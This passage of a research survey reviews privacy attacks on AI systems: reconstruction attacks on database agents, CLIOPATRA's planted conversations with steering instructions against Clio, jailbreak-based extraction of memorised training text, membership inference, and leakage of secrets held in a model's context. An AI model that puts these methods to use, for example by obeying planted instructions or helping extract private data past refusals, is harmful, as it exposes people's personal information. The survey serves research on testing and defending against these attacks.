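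The low success rates do not limit what an attacker can learn. With 25 cases, 12% is three successes and 4% is one. Even if the cases were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 25 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The sample was not random, because Wang and colleagues chose the templates to cover different methods. They also fixed every case in advance, whereas a real attacker can learn from failures and try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

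An attack can also fail because the agent performs its tasks poorly. DataInterpreter, one of the open-source systems, often failed to connect the task to the database at all, and Wang and colleagues attribute its low overall rates to this. The Databricks result is more encouraging because its agent blocked most attempts to make it break its rules, often citing the policy that applied. However, in the one case where an attack of this type succeeded, the agent had planned the queries itself.

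### Training a model to recognise risky sequences

In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to detect when a series of questions that look harmless would together reveal protected information. The administrator writes a rule in plain language, for example that nobody may see students' names together with whether they have a learning disability. For each new question, the model receives the rule, the structure of the database, and the earlier questions and queries in the conversation. It then determines whether answering would break the rule and, if not, writes the query.

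Real examples of such attacks are scarce, so the researchers had a larger language model invent them. They identified nine unsafe patterns, such as asking about a group and then its complement, or gradually narrowing a group. The larger model wrote sequences that followed these patterns, along with similar but safe ones, and added step-by-step reasoning about each. This produced 28,883 examples.

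The researchers trained two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to imitate the examples. Each model then wrote eight answers to every training question. Software checked the safety decision and the query in each answer, and further training made correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

On ShieldSQL, a test of 540 sequences, the 8-billion-parameter model made the right safety decision 84.6% of the time, up from 52.4% before this training. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 79.1%. The trained model caught 96% of attacks that used complements and 80% of those that used inferences from totals. It also refused about 16% of the safe requests.

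However, Liu and colleagues built ShieldSQL with the same process as the training data, so it tests patterns the model was trained on. On SecureSQL, an older test built by a different process, the model was right only 64.4% of the time and caught roughly half of the unsafe requests. GPT-4o caught far more of them but refused more than half of the safe ones.

These results show that training can make simple attacks less likely to work. They don't give a guarantee, even for complements, because an attacker can reword a question that the model refused. Each training example contains only one to three questions, while reconstructing a large table takes thousands. The model also has no access to other users' conversations.

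Its input doesn't include the records, so its refusals, like those of a simulatable auditor, can't reveal anything about them. But unlike that auditor, it can wrongly allow a question that exposes someone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still performs well below human experts.

### Summaries of many people's conversations

AI companies also use language models to summarise what their users talk about. Here the private records are conversations, and the output is mostly text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. It has four layers of protection:

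1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again with instructions to omit private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

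Tamkin and colleagues write that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to such rich descriptions, so they relied on testing. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final output.

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers design studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only the group descriptions and totals, which Anthropic also published.

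Dinur and Nissim's attack applies poorly to this system. Outsiders can't run thousands of queries, and Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, so answers from different studies mostly concern different conversations. Within one study, readers can still recover a withheld figure by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system withholds the figure for high frustration because the group is too small, but readers can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't consider this harmful unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

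The descriptions can also leak information directly. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 invented conversations. When the group summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleting text that matched certain patterns removed all these leaks, but left only 32 of the 54 groups. Some patterns were designed to match the planted strings, which made the test easier than real use. Mehta also looked only for exact copies, so the result doesn't show what readers could infer from the remaining text.

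### An attack that adds conversations

Anyone with a Claude account can add conversations to the data that Clio may analyse. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, used this to attack a copy of the system on their own computers. The attacker knows a few facts about a target and plants conversations that resemble the target's. The planted conversations and the target's form a group that is large enough to publish but contains only one real person. The planted text also includes instructions that steer Clio's models towards revealing the target's details.

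The researchers mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public collection, and the attacker tried to work out each target's disease from their age, sex and one symptom. The attack worked best when the copy of Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, where the attacker named a disease for 65% of targets and was right in 98% of those cases. With Anthropic's own models, the attacker named a disease for only 17% of targets but was always right.

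The attack became harder with more conversations, because the planted ones were less likely to end up in the same group as the target's. With 100,000 conversations and Anthropic's models, an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one still succeeded against only 2% of targets, though that would be a serious breach for those people.

Clio's final check missed these leaks. In a separate test, Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 group descriptions that revealed a target's disease and had models rate them using Clio's instructions. The models flagged none of them and gave the best possible privacy rating to more than half. The stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that age and sex were common demographic information. The check looked for identifying details in the text, but the attacker identified the target by combining ordinary details with prior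 knowledge.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical. It doesn't reveal the sampling period until after a study, so attackers wouldn't know when to plant conversations. The random sample would also have to include enough of the planted conversations, and the resulting description would have to get past human reviewers. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

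Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also cite Anthropic's reports of malicious users creating very large numbers of conversations. Their experiments don't show how likely a real attack is, because the target's conversation was always in the data. But Anthropic's argument depends on how much effort an attack would take, and a larger minimum group size increases that effort without limiting what a successful attacker could learn.

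### Differentially private alternatives

Differential privacy does limit this, because its guarantee holds whatever the other records are, including any an attacker has planted. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google applied it to a system similar to Clio. Urania groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the size of each group. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system counts the keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts. Another model writes the group's summary from the most common keywords alone. Since that model never receives the conversations, nothing it writes can weaken the guarantee.

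Stronger privacy makes Urania's summaries less detailed. Liu, Cohen and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a non-private system also appeared in Urania's summaries. Without noise, the figure was 91%. With a total privacy loss (ε) of about 17, it was 72%, and with an ε of about 5, it was only 8%. The number of groups fell from roughly 3,700 at the higher ε to 300 at the lower one. Even an ε of 5 gives almost no protection in the worst case.

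The guarantee also covers each conversation rather than each person, so the total ε for someone with 20 conversations in the data could be 20 times as large.

Real attacks may achieve much less than the worst case allows. Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Urania, tried their attack on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, which guarantees almost no privacy. With Anthropic's models, only 48% of the diseases the attacker named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At an ε of 50, 65% were correct.

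Google has since built a system that releases no written descriptions. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes how a language model analyses people's data inside secure hardware. Slides on the website of USENIX, a computing association, show the model sorting transcripts into categories such as "business meeting". The system limits how much each person can add to the counts and then adds noise. Analysts can give the model any instructions, but they receive only the categories and noisy counts. The slides give an ε of 1, covering everything a user contributes, for the step that decides which categories to reveal.

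## Does it apply to what a model memorised in training?

Dinur and Nissim's theorem doesn't apply directly to personal data in a model's weights, because a model can't accurately count the people it was trained on. If a user asks how many people in the training data live in Leeds and have diabetes, a chatbot will either decline or give a number that sounds plausible. An attacker can't build useful equations from such numbers, but may not need to, because if the training text included someone's address, the model might reveal it in a single answer.

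### Checking the premises again

Some of the theorem's premises hold. The model's weights stay the same until the company releases a new version, so every answer depends on the same training data. Users can describe any group they like and ask as many questions as they can afford.

The premise that answers are accurate fails here, because a model doesn't look anything up in its training text when it answers. The practical attack still works when somewhat under a quarter of the answers are wildly wrong, but nearly all of a model's answers would be. Averaging repeated answers wouldn't help either, because the numbers being averaged would be invented.

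It is also unclear what would count as a record in training data. One person may appear in a single forum post and another in thousands of news articles, while a third shares a name with hundreds of other people. The theorem's attacker starts with identifying details for everyone in the database, but nobody has such a list for the people in a training set's web pages.

Other outputs might still be accurate statistics about the training data, as the coefficients of a logistic regression can be. But to turn a language model's outputs into equations, an attacker would probably need almost all of the training text and the exact training procedure. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, the privacy researcher Josep Domingo-Ferrer notes that machine learning has no formal framework for reconstruction like Dinur and Nissim's, although others have proved some bounds on the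 risk.

### The argument that the danger is overstated

Domingo-Ferrer also argues that attacks on trained models work less well in practice than the literature suggests. If so, safeguards that make models much less accurate may often be unnecessary.

One of his arguments concerns membership inference. Suppose Alice discovers that a record with her neighbour Neil's age, job and postcode was in a training set. Unless the set covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the set covers everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was in it. This argument suits tables of anonymous records better than web text, which often contains full names and email addresses.

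He also points out that attackers can't test every possible record. If a record contains 64 or more bits of information, trying all the possibilities is as hard as guessing a cryptographic key. But if a model has memorised a text, that text can be one of its most likely outputs. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes getting ChatGPT to write out an exact bitcoin address, which contains about 160 random bits.

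A third argument, which is harder to answer, is that an attacker who gets a plausible address from a model cannot objectively tell whether it is real, because the attacker has no access to the training data. Models do invent such details, so any claim to have reconstructed training data needs a test that separates memorised text from good guesses.

### Defining reconstruction for a trained model

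In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, including Nissim, tried to define what such an attack has to achieve. They imagine an image model whose training set is half copies of the Mona Lisa and half private photos of ordinary people. An attacker who produces the Mona Lisa has shown nothing, because anyone could guess that it was there. Earlier definitions therefore required an attacker to do better than the best fixed guess. But "the Mona Lisa" is always a correct guess, so nobody can do better, and even recovering a private photo wouldn't count as a success.

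Their solution is to compare the attacker with themselves. Let *S* be the real training set and *T* a new dataset from the same source that played no part in training. The attacker examines the model and produces a guess *z*. The training method resists reconstruction if, for every attacker,

$$\Pr[z \text{ matches } S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[z \text{ matches } T] + \delta$$

Producing the Mona Lisa gives the attacker no advantage because it matches both datasets, whereas a private photo matches only *S*. Cohen and colleagues show that differential privacy is a special case of this approach, and that other versions give weaker but meaningful protection.

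This definition applies to a training method, but someone attacking a chatbot has only one finished model. For that case, Cohen and colleagues call a text extractable if a short program can produce it using the model, but no equally short program can produce it without the model. Suppose the shortest program that prints a certain letter without the model has 2,000 characters, and a 100-character program can get the letter by prompting the model. The extraction then scores 1 − 100/2,000 = 0.95 out of 1. Nearly all of the letter must have come from the model, because 100 characters are too few to contain it.

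The definition works less well for short personal facts. The ten digits of a phone number are shorter than almost any prompt, so extracting one number would not count as memorisation, even if the model had certainly memorised it. Researchers also have no general way to find the shortest program that prints a text, so in practice they can only check how far standard compression software shrinks it.

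*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct definition, called counterfactual memorisation. It compares how well models handle a passage when their training data included it and when it didn't. Like differential privacy, this measures the effect of one piece of data. But it requires training many models, which takes far too much compute for the largest ones.

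### Comparing with text the model never saw

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose a test that takes less computation. It compares passages from a model's training data with similar passages that can't have been in that data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, and 5,000 from entries written after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each passage and checked whether its continuation matched the passage exactly.

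With continuations of 10 tokens, the model was right for 7.54% of the training passages. Judging by the comparison passages, it would have been right for 1.84% without any memorisation, because capable models often guess a few ordinary words correctly. About a quarter of the matches were therefore not evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly all of the matches came from memorisation.

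This largely answers Domingo-Ferrer's objection that there is no objective criterion, at least when suitable comparison text exists. It also supports his suspicion that some published attacks look better than they are. For personal data, a text's predictability matters as well as its length. A random phone number is much harder to guess than a standard privacy notice, even though it is shorter.

Cooper and colleagues also show that a model can memorise text that nobody could realistically get it to write. They measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public, would continue each passage of *The Da Vinci Code* correctly, and used a later book by the same author for comparison. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely enough to appear within 100,000 attempts. A passage that only just counted as memorised would take about 3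 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

### Why models may have to memorise

Better training methods may not be able to avoid memorisation. Cohen and colleagues summarise proofs by Vitaly Feldman, Gavin Brown and others that, for some learning tasks, any sufficiently accurate model must contain a lot of information about its training data. Feldman argues that if many kinds of example appear only once in the training data, a model that ignores them will make more mistakes when similar cases come up later. It's impossible to predict during training which of these examples will matter, so the model has to keep information about many that won't.

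These results are the closest counterpart to Dinur and Nissim's theorem for trained models, because they also show that high accuracy requires giving up some privacy. But they cover particular learning tasks, and it is uncertain how well those tasks represent predicting web text. Most of the proofs also give no efficient way to extract the information from the model, whereas Dinur and Nissim's second theorem comes with a practical attack. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether anyone can extract personal data from real models.

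### Extraction despite refusals

In 2023, refusal training and other training for conversation seemed to have stopped models from reproducing text they had memorised. When Nasr and colleagues prompted ChatGPT with random snippets of text, only 0.02% of its output consisted of long passages copied from the web. For a similar OpenAI model without the chat training, the figure was at least 0.85%.

The protection depended on how people asked. Researchers have repeatedly found prompts that get past such training, and the one that Nasr and colleagues used made ChatGPT copy training text about 150 times as often as usual. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, which they checked against nine terabytes of web text. They also examined 15,000 outputs for personal data and found that 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. Of the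 outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 85.8% contained genuine ones. An attacker without access to the training data could therefore have assumed that such details were genuine and usually been right.

However, Nasr and colleagues couldn't choose whose details they got, so their attack is more useful to a spammer who wants any working phone numbers than to someone looking for a former partner. It also worked only on that version of ChatGPT. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing the attack.

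More recent measurements mostly use books, because researchers can compare the output with a known text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel they extracted from each model in a single run, counting only long, nearly exact passages.

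| Model | Did it need a bypass? | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts as Claude to bypass, and then refused to continue after the first chapter. Refusals can make extraction much harder. But these figures can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and didn't try to find the most that anyone could extract. All four models are also more than a year old.

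Harry Potter is an extreme case because many web pages quote it, and models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Most of the experiments with eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. A private person's address may appear on only one page, so these results are weak evidence of how often a model could reproduce it. They do show that refusals didn't reliably stop a model from reproducing text it had memorised well.

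### Filters that block exact copies

Output filters that block text copied from the training data can reveal what is in that data, and they miss a lot of memorised content. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stopped models from writing even short word sequences found in the training data. The models often produced near-copies anyway, with a different spelling, a changed punctuation mark or "&" instead of "and". By one measure, a model had memorised up to twice as much text when near-copies were counted as well as exact ones.

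Filters of this kind suit copyright better than privacy. GitHub's filter for Copilot blocked matches of about 150 characters, but a name and home address usually take up fewer than 80. A stricter filter could catch the exact sentence "Anna Keller was treated for depression in 2019" but miss "In 2019, Anna Keller had treatment for depression", which reveals the same diagnosis. To block every possible rewording, a filter would have to recognise the fact itself, and even then a combination of permitted answers could reveal it.

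### Membership inference on large models

An attacker who can't extract a document might still find out whether it was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran probably the most thorough test of this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on different random selections of web text. This let them learn how a model typically responds to passages that were in its training data and to passages that weren't.

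Even with this advantage, the attack was only moderately successful. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would pick the training passage 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the model's size, compared with 50% for guessing. In one comparison, training a model on each passage twice instead of once raised the figure from 62% to 74%. The attack would be much harder against a commercial model, because training even one similar model for comparison would cost too much.

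Attacks are also less reliable when few of the candidate documents were in the training data. Suppose an attack flags 10% of the documents that were in the data and 1% of those that weren't. If only one in a thousand candidates was in the data, about 99% of the flagged documents will be false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the precision of a leading attack, which Hayes and colleagues used, falls substantially under realistic assumptions if the model isn't overfitted (fitted too closely to its training examples).

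These results support Domingo-Ferrer's view of membership inference, but they don't show that extraction is equally difficult. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily the attack could identify a passage as training data and how easily they could extract it. An average is also a poor guide to the risk for the few people whose details a model has memorised word for word.

### Why refusal training leaves the data in place

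Refusal training makes small changes to the same weights that hold what the model memorised earlier. It rewards refusals, which the model can learn to give without losing the underlying fact. That explains why a bypass could make ChatGPT write out text that had seemed to be gone.

A memorised fact may also influence answers to questions the model doesn't refuse. Suppose a model has memorised Anna's address but refuses to give it. A user could ask for a story in which Anna walks to her nearest station, and the model might name the right one. A company could train the model to refuse that request too, but there are many others like it.

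Staufer (2025) likewise notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that output filters don't remove anything from the model. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove information, but Staufer reports that people can often recover it afterwards. It is also difficult to confirm that a model has lost a fact, because each fact is entangled with many others.

All this matters more when a company publishes the weights. Users can then run the model without the company's output filter and train it until it stops refusing. They can also calculate the exact probability the model gives to any text. This would let an attacker compare possible answers, such as ten streets where Anna might live, even if the model would almost never write the right one unprompted. If someone later discovers that the model has memorised private data, the company can't recall the copies already downloaded.

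### Models fine-tuned on private records

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own documents. This makes memorisation more dangerous because the documents may be private and training may repeat each one several times. Membership in the collection can itself be sensitive. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on letters about its cancer patients, finding out that Neil's letter was among them reveals that he has cancer. Even Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership inference works far better on fine-tuning data than on the original training data.

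*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) studied three attacks on models fine-tuned on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. In the first, the attacker knows nothing about the data and collects whatever names and addresses the model writes. In the second, the attacker tries to fill a gap in a sentence, such as "John Doe lives in ___, England". In the third, the attacker also has a list of possible answers, which makes the task much easier because the model only has to make the right answer more likely than the others.

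The attacks extracted up to ten times as many personal details as earlier methods. Differentially private training greatly reduced the leakage, but about 3% of the personal details still leaked. Lukas and colleagues explain that the guarantee covered individual records, but the same address can appear in many records.

Fine-tuning doesn't turn a model into a reliable database, however. In *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life From a Week of First-Person Video?* (2025), a researcher fine-tuned GPT-4o on written summaries of 54 hours of video from their own life. The model correctly gave the researcher's gender, approximate age and occupation, but invented names and birthdays.

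### What models associate with a private person's name

The evidence so far concerns text, but most people care more about what a chatbot can reveal about them by name. Chatbots can often reveal a lot about public figures. Staufer tested 15 open models on 200 people and found that larger models had memorised more, especially about people with a large web presence.

The evidence is weaker for private people. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that attackers could rarely get a specific email address or phone number from a name alone, unless the name and that address or number often appeared together in the training data.

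Correct answers don't always come from memory. In some of the tests in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), most of the email addresses the model got right were not word-for-word copies of training text. Many addresses follow a pattern such as first name, dot, surname, so a model can sometimes guess one.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) let 303 people in 19 EU countries check what GPT-4o produced about them. Participants gave their full name and chose from 50 features, such as eye colour or employer. The model's top guess was right 45% of the time overall and at least 60% of the time for 11 features, including sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (about 83%), native language (78%) and eye colour (74%). The model did worst on height, weight and date of birth.

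The model could have guessed much of this. A first name usually indicates someone's sex, and answering "heterosexual" every time might do as well as the model did on sexual orientation. Eight participants checked the model's answer for how many people they had killed, which was presumably zero, and seven of them judged it correct.

The differences between participants also suggest that the model relied partly on clues in their names. It was right 50% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% of the time for the others. It also did slightly worse on rare names, whereas one would expect it to do better on them if it were mainly recalling records, because fewer people share them. However, accuracy was 61% for details that participants had seen or put online and 32% for other details. Some of that gap may reflect memorisation, though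 people may also be more likely to post details that are easy to guess.

Staufer and Morehouse doubt that the model was just giving the most common answer, because it was also fairly accurate for less common traits such as blue eyes. But the prompts may have helped the model, because they included the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in among 20 random pairs of letters. A model given "bl" can complete it as "blue" without any information about the person. The tool adjusts for answers that would be likely for anyone, but this may not fully remove the effect.

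The study provides even less evidence about the most sensitive details. In a separate survey, people worried most about their phone number, home address and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of participants chose to test their phone number or medical conditions.

### Correct guesses without memorised records

A correct answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) lists several possibilities: the model may have memorised a record, inferred the fact from other clues, combined separate pieces of training data, or used what is true of most people. A correct full date of birth suggests that the date was in the training data, because a guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, but a correct native language is very weak evidence of this.

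A model's confidence doesn't show that it memorised an answer either. When Staufer and colleagues tested eight models on invented names, some confidently gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. Made-up answers about a real person can still harm that person if others believe them.

Models can also infer personal details from a person's writing. Staufer cites a 2023 study by Robin Staab and others in which models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. For example, someone who mentions a local tram line and uses a regional word for bread roll may reveal their city. The model needs only the posts a user pastes into the chat and general knowledge about trams and dialects, even if it saw nothing about that person in training.

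Removing the person's data from the training set would make no difference, and neither would differentially private training, because the inference comes from general patterns, as with Mary and the smoking study. A company can train its model to refuse to guess where a writer lives, which may stop casual users. But the attacker already has the posts and can give them to another model that doesn't refuse.

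## Can a model keep a fact in its context secret while it answers other questions?

A model can usually avoid stating a fact in its context, but the fact may still affect its other answers enough for someone to work it out. Suppose a personal assistant is given the user's PIN in its instructions and told never to reveal it. The model refuses if someone asks for the PIN, but it provides 20 random numbers if asked, and the PIN may influence which numbers it picks.

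Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* on eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in each model's instructions and told the model not to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They also asked for the number directly in five ways, including by telling the model to repeat its instructions word for word. None of these 160 requests revealed a secret.

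Answers to ordinary requests revealed much more. The researchers used them to recover every two-digit secret they tested on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of the four-digit secrets on Claude Opus 4.6. A random guess at a four-digit number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

### How the decoder works

The attack relies on a decoder, a small language model that predicts the secret from another model's answers. It has three steps:

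1. The attacker writes instructions containing a secret of their own choosing, sends them to the commercial model with ordinary tasks, and collects the answers. In most tests, Fairoze and colleagues used 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers to each task for every secret.
2. The attacker trains the decoder on these answers. Since the attacker chose the secrets, they can correct the decoder whenever it predicts a wrong digit.
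3. The attacker sends similar tasks to the assistant that holds the real secret. The decoder estimates how likely each possible digit is, combining the evidence from several answers.

The attacker sees only text, like any user. The first step costs the most, but the attacker can do it on their own account, where the owner of the targeted assistant won't notice. For two-digit secrets, it cost about $134 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $7 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same decoder then works against other assistants that use the same model.

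For longer secrets, the attacker can find one digit at a time. If the first digit seems to be 7, the attacker next asks for random four-digit numbers that start with 7. This raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 from 44% to 82%, at a cost of about $5,000. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 44% for the simpler method.

These are best-case figures, because Fairoze and colleagues report the most successful combination of task and decoder for each model. Still, the answers did reveal information about the secrets. When they trained the same decoders on answers paired with the wrong secrets, the advantage over guessing almost disappeared.

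The attacker must know which model the assistant uses and how many digits the secret has. Requests for lists of random numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing and longer conversations revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked something about one- and two-digit secrets but nothing detectable about longer ones. With eight-digit secrets, the attack got at most 41% of digits right, compared with 10% for guessing.

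Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an attacker who plants instructions for an assistant can sometimes make it pass on a secret in disguised form. The results above required no such manipulation.

### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

A program that picks two-digit numbers at random will write 47 about once in every 100 numbers. A model told to protect 47 may write it much less often, which reveals the secret. If the model chose evenly among the other 99 values, fewer than one of them, on average, would still be missing after 500 numbers, or 25 lists of 20. This leaks information much as a data-dependent refusal does, although the model never visibly refuses.

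Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance suppression. They measure it as

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{\text{how often the model writes the secret}}{\text{how often it would by chance}}$$

A suppression score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes it as often as expected by chance. Across the eight models, the ranking by suppression closely matched the ranking by leakage, with a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that leak little. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation was 0.50, which means little with only three data points. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

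A second experiment supports the explanation better. Fairoze and colleagues put several two-digit numbers in the context and told the model to protect only one. With the simplest instructions, the decoder found the protected number 54% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. It found the other numbers about 1% of the time, which is no better than chance. Gemini never wrote the protected number, and Claude wrote it 2 to 11 times less often than the others. When the secret was one line in a memory file full of other numbers, the decoder's success rate fell to 3% for Claude but was 60% for Gemini.

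The models probably avoid both the secret and numbers that resemble it, such as those that start with the same digit. Avoiding the exact secret can't be the whole explanation. Ten lists of 20 numbers leave 98% of all four-digit numbers unmentioned, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from a single missing number. With eight-digit secrets, a model would practically never write the secret by accident, yet the decoder always got the first digit right for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

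Secrets can affect answers that contain no numbers. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues gave models a one-digit secret and 178 real user prompts, then deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder that used a numerical summary of each answer's meaning identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used the length of the answers was right 41% of the time. Answers to everyday questions can therefore reveal a one-digit secret, even though answers to open-ended tasks revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

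### Firmer instructions can leak more

If avoidance causes the leak, telling a model more forcefully to protect a number could make the number easier to find. Fairoze and colleagues compared several wordings of the instruction. The table shows the share of digits their decoder got right for two-digit secrets, where random guessing would get 10% right.

| Model | One-line request | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
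|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 43% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 42% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 70% | 68% |

The decoder was trained only on answers given under the standard instruction. Its low scores for the one-line request may partly reflect that mismatch, and a decoder trained on answers given under that request might score higher. The mismatch can't explain why the formal policy leaked more than the standard instruction, since a mismatch should lower the score. But each figure comes from a single run with only ten secrets.

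Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found that a model leaked less about a secret PIN when its instructions were stricter. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, for ten random even numbers. From one such list, they tried to tell which of four PINs the model's instructions contained, or whether there was none. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 79% of the time when the instructions simply said not to reveal the PIN, 60% when they added that the PIN must not affect the numbers, and 44% when they warned of an audit for leaks.

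The two studies used different models and wordings, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues' instructions described the problem itself, while the formal policy mostly listed forms in which the model must not disclose the number. Neither study found an instruction that reliably stopped the leak in every model.

### Secret words in stories

Models also leak secrets in ordinary prose. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in a story, but related ideas often did. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a character tightening its strings.

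In the main test, a model read two stories written with different secret words and chose which story matched a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. Holtzman and West also tried a stronger instruction that required the writer to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret.

| Model that wrote the stories | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid anything related |
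|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

A score far below 50% reveals as much as one far above it, because an attacker who knows the pattern can choose the other story. Claude Opus 4.6, told to avoid anything related to "patience", wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. Reversing the guesses for GPT-5.4 under the stronger instruction would make them right 91% of the time. Judged by distance from 50%, the stronger instruction made the stories easier to tell apart for four of the seven models and harder for the other three, and DeepSeek's stories became nearly impossible to match.

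The stronger instruction did help against a reader who had to name the word without being given options. With up to 20 guesses, such a reader found the word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The stronger instruction may therefore protect a secret that could be anything, but not one that an attacker has narrowed down to a few possibilities or one that has only two to begin with, such as whether someone is pregnant.

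Several stories together can also reveal what one story would not. When told to hide its secret word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even for unrelated words such as "copper". When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead. Anyone who had seen several of the other stories could have noticed the exception.

The effect disappears when the task gives the model few choices. Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same when they asked for numbers from 1 to 10. The lists were nearly identical and revealed nothing about the PIN.

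Secrecy instructions often reduced leakage in the stories, unlike with numbers. When Holtzman and West gave the models a word without asking them to keep it secret, the reader matched the stories almost perfectly for four of the five models. The ordinary secrecy instruction lowered the reader's accuracy by at least 20 percentage points for those four, but made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6. Models seem to write stories related to a word in their context by default, and secrecy instructions weaken or reverse that tendency.

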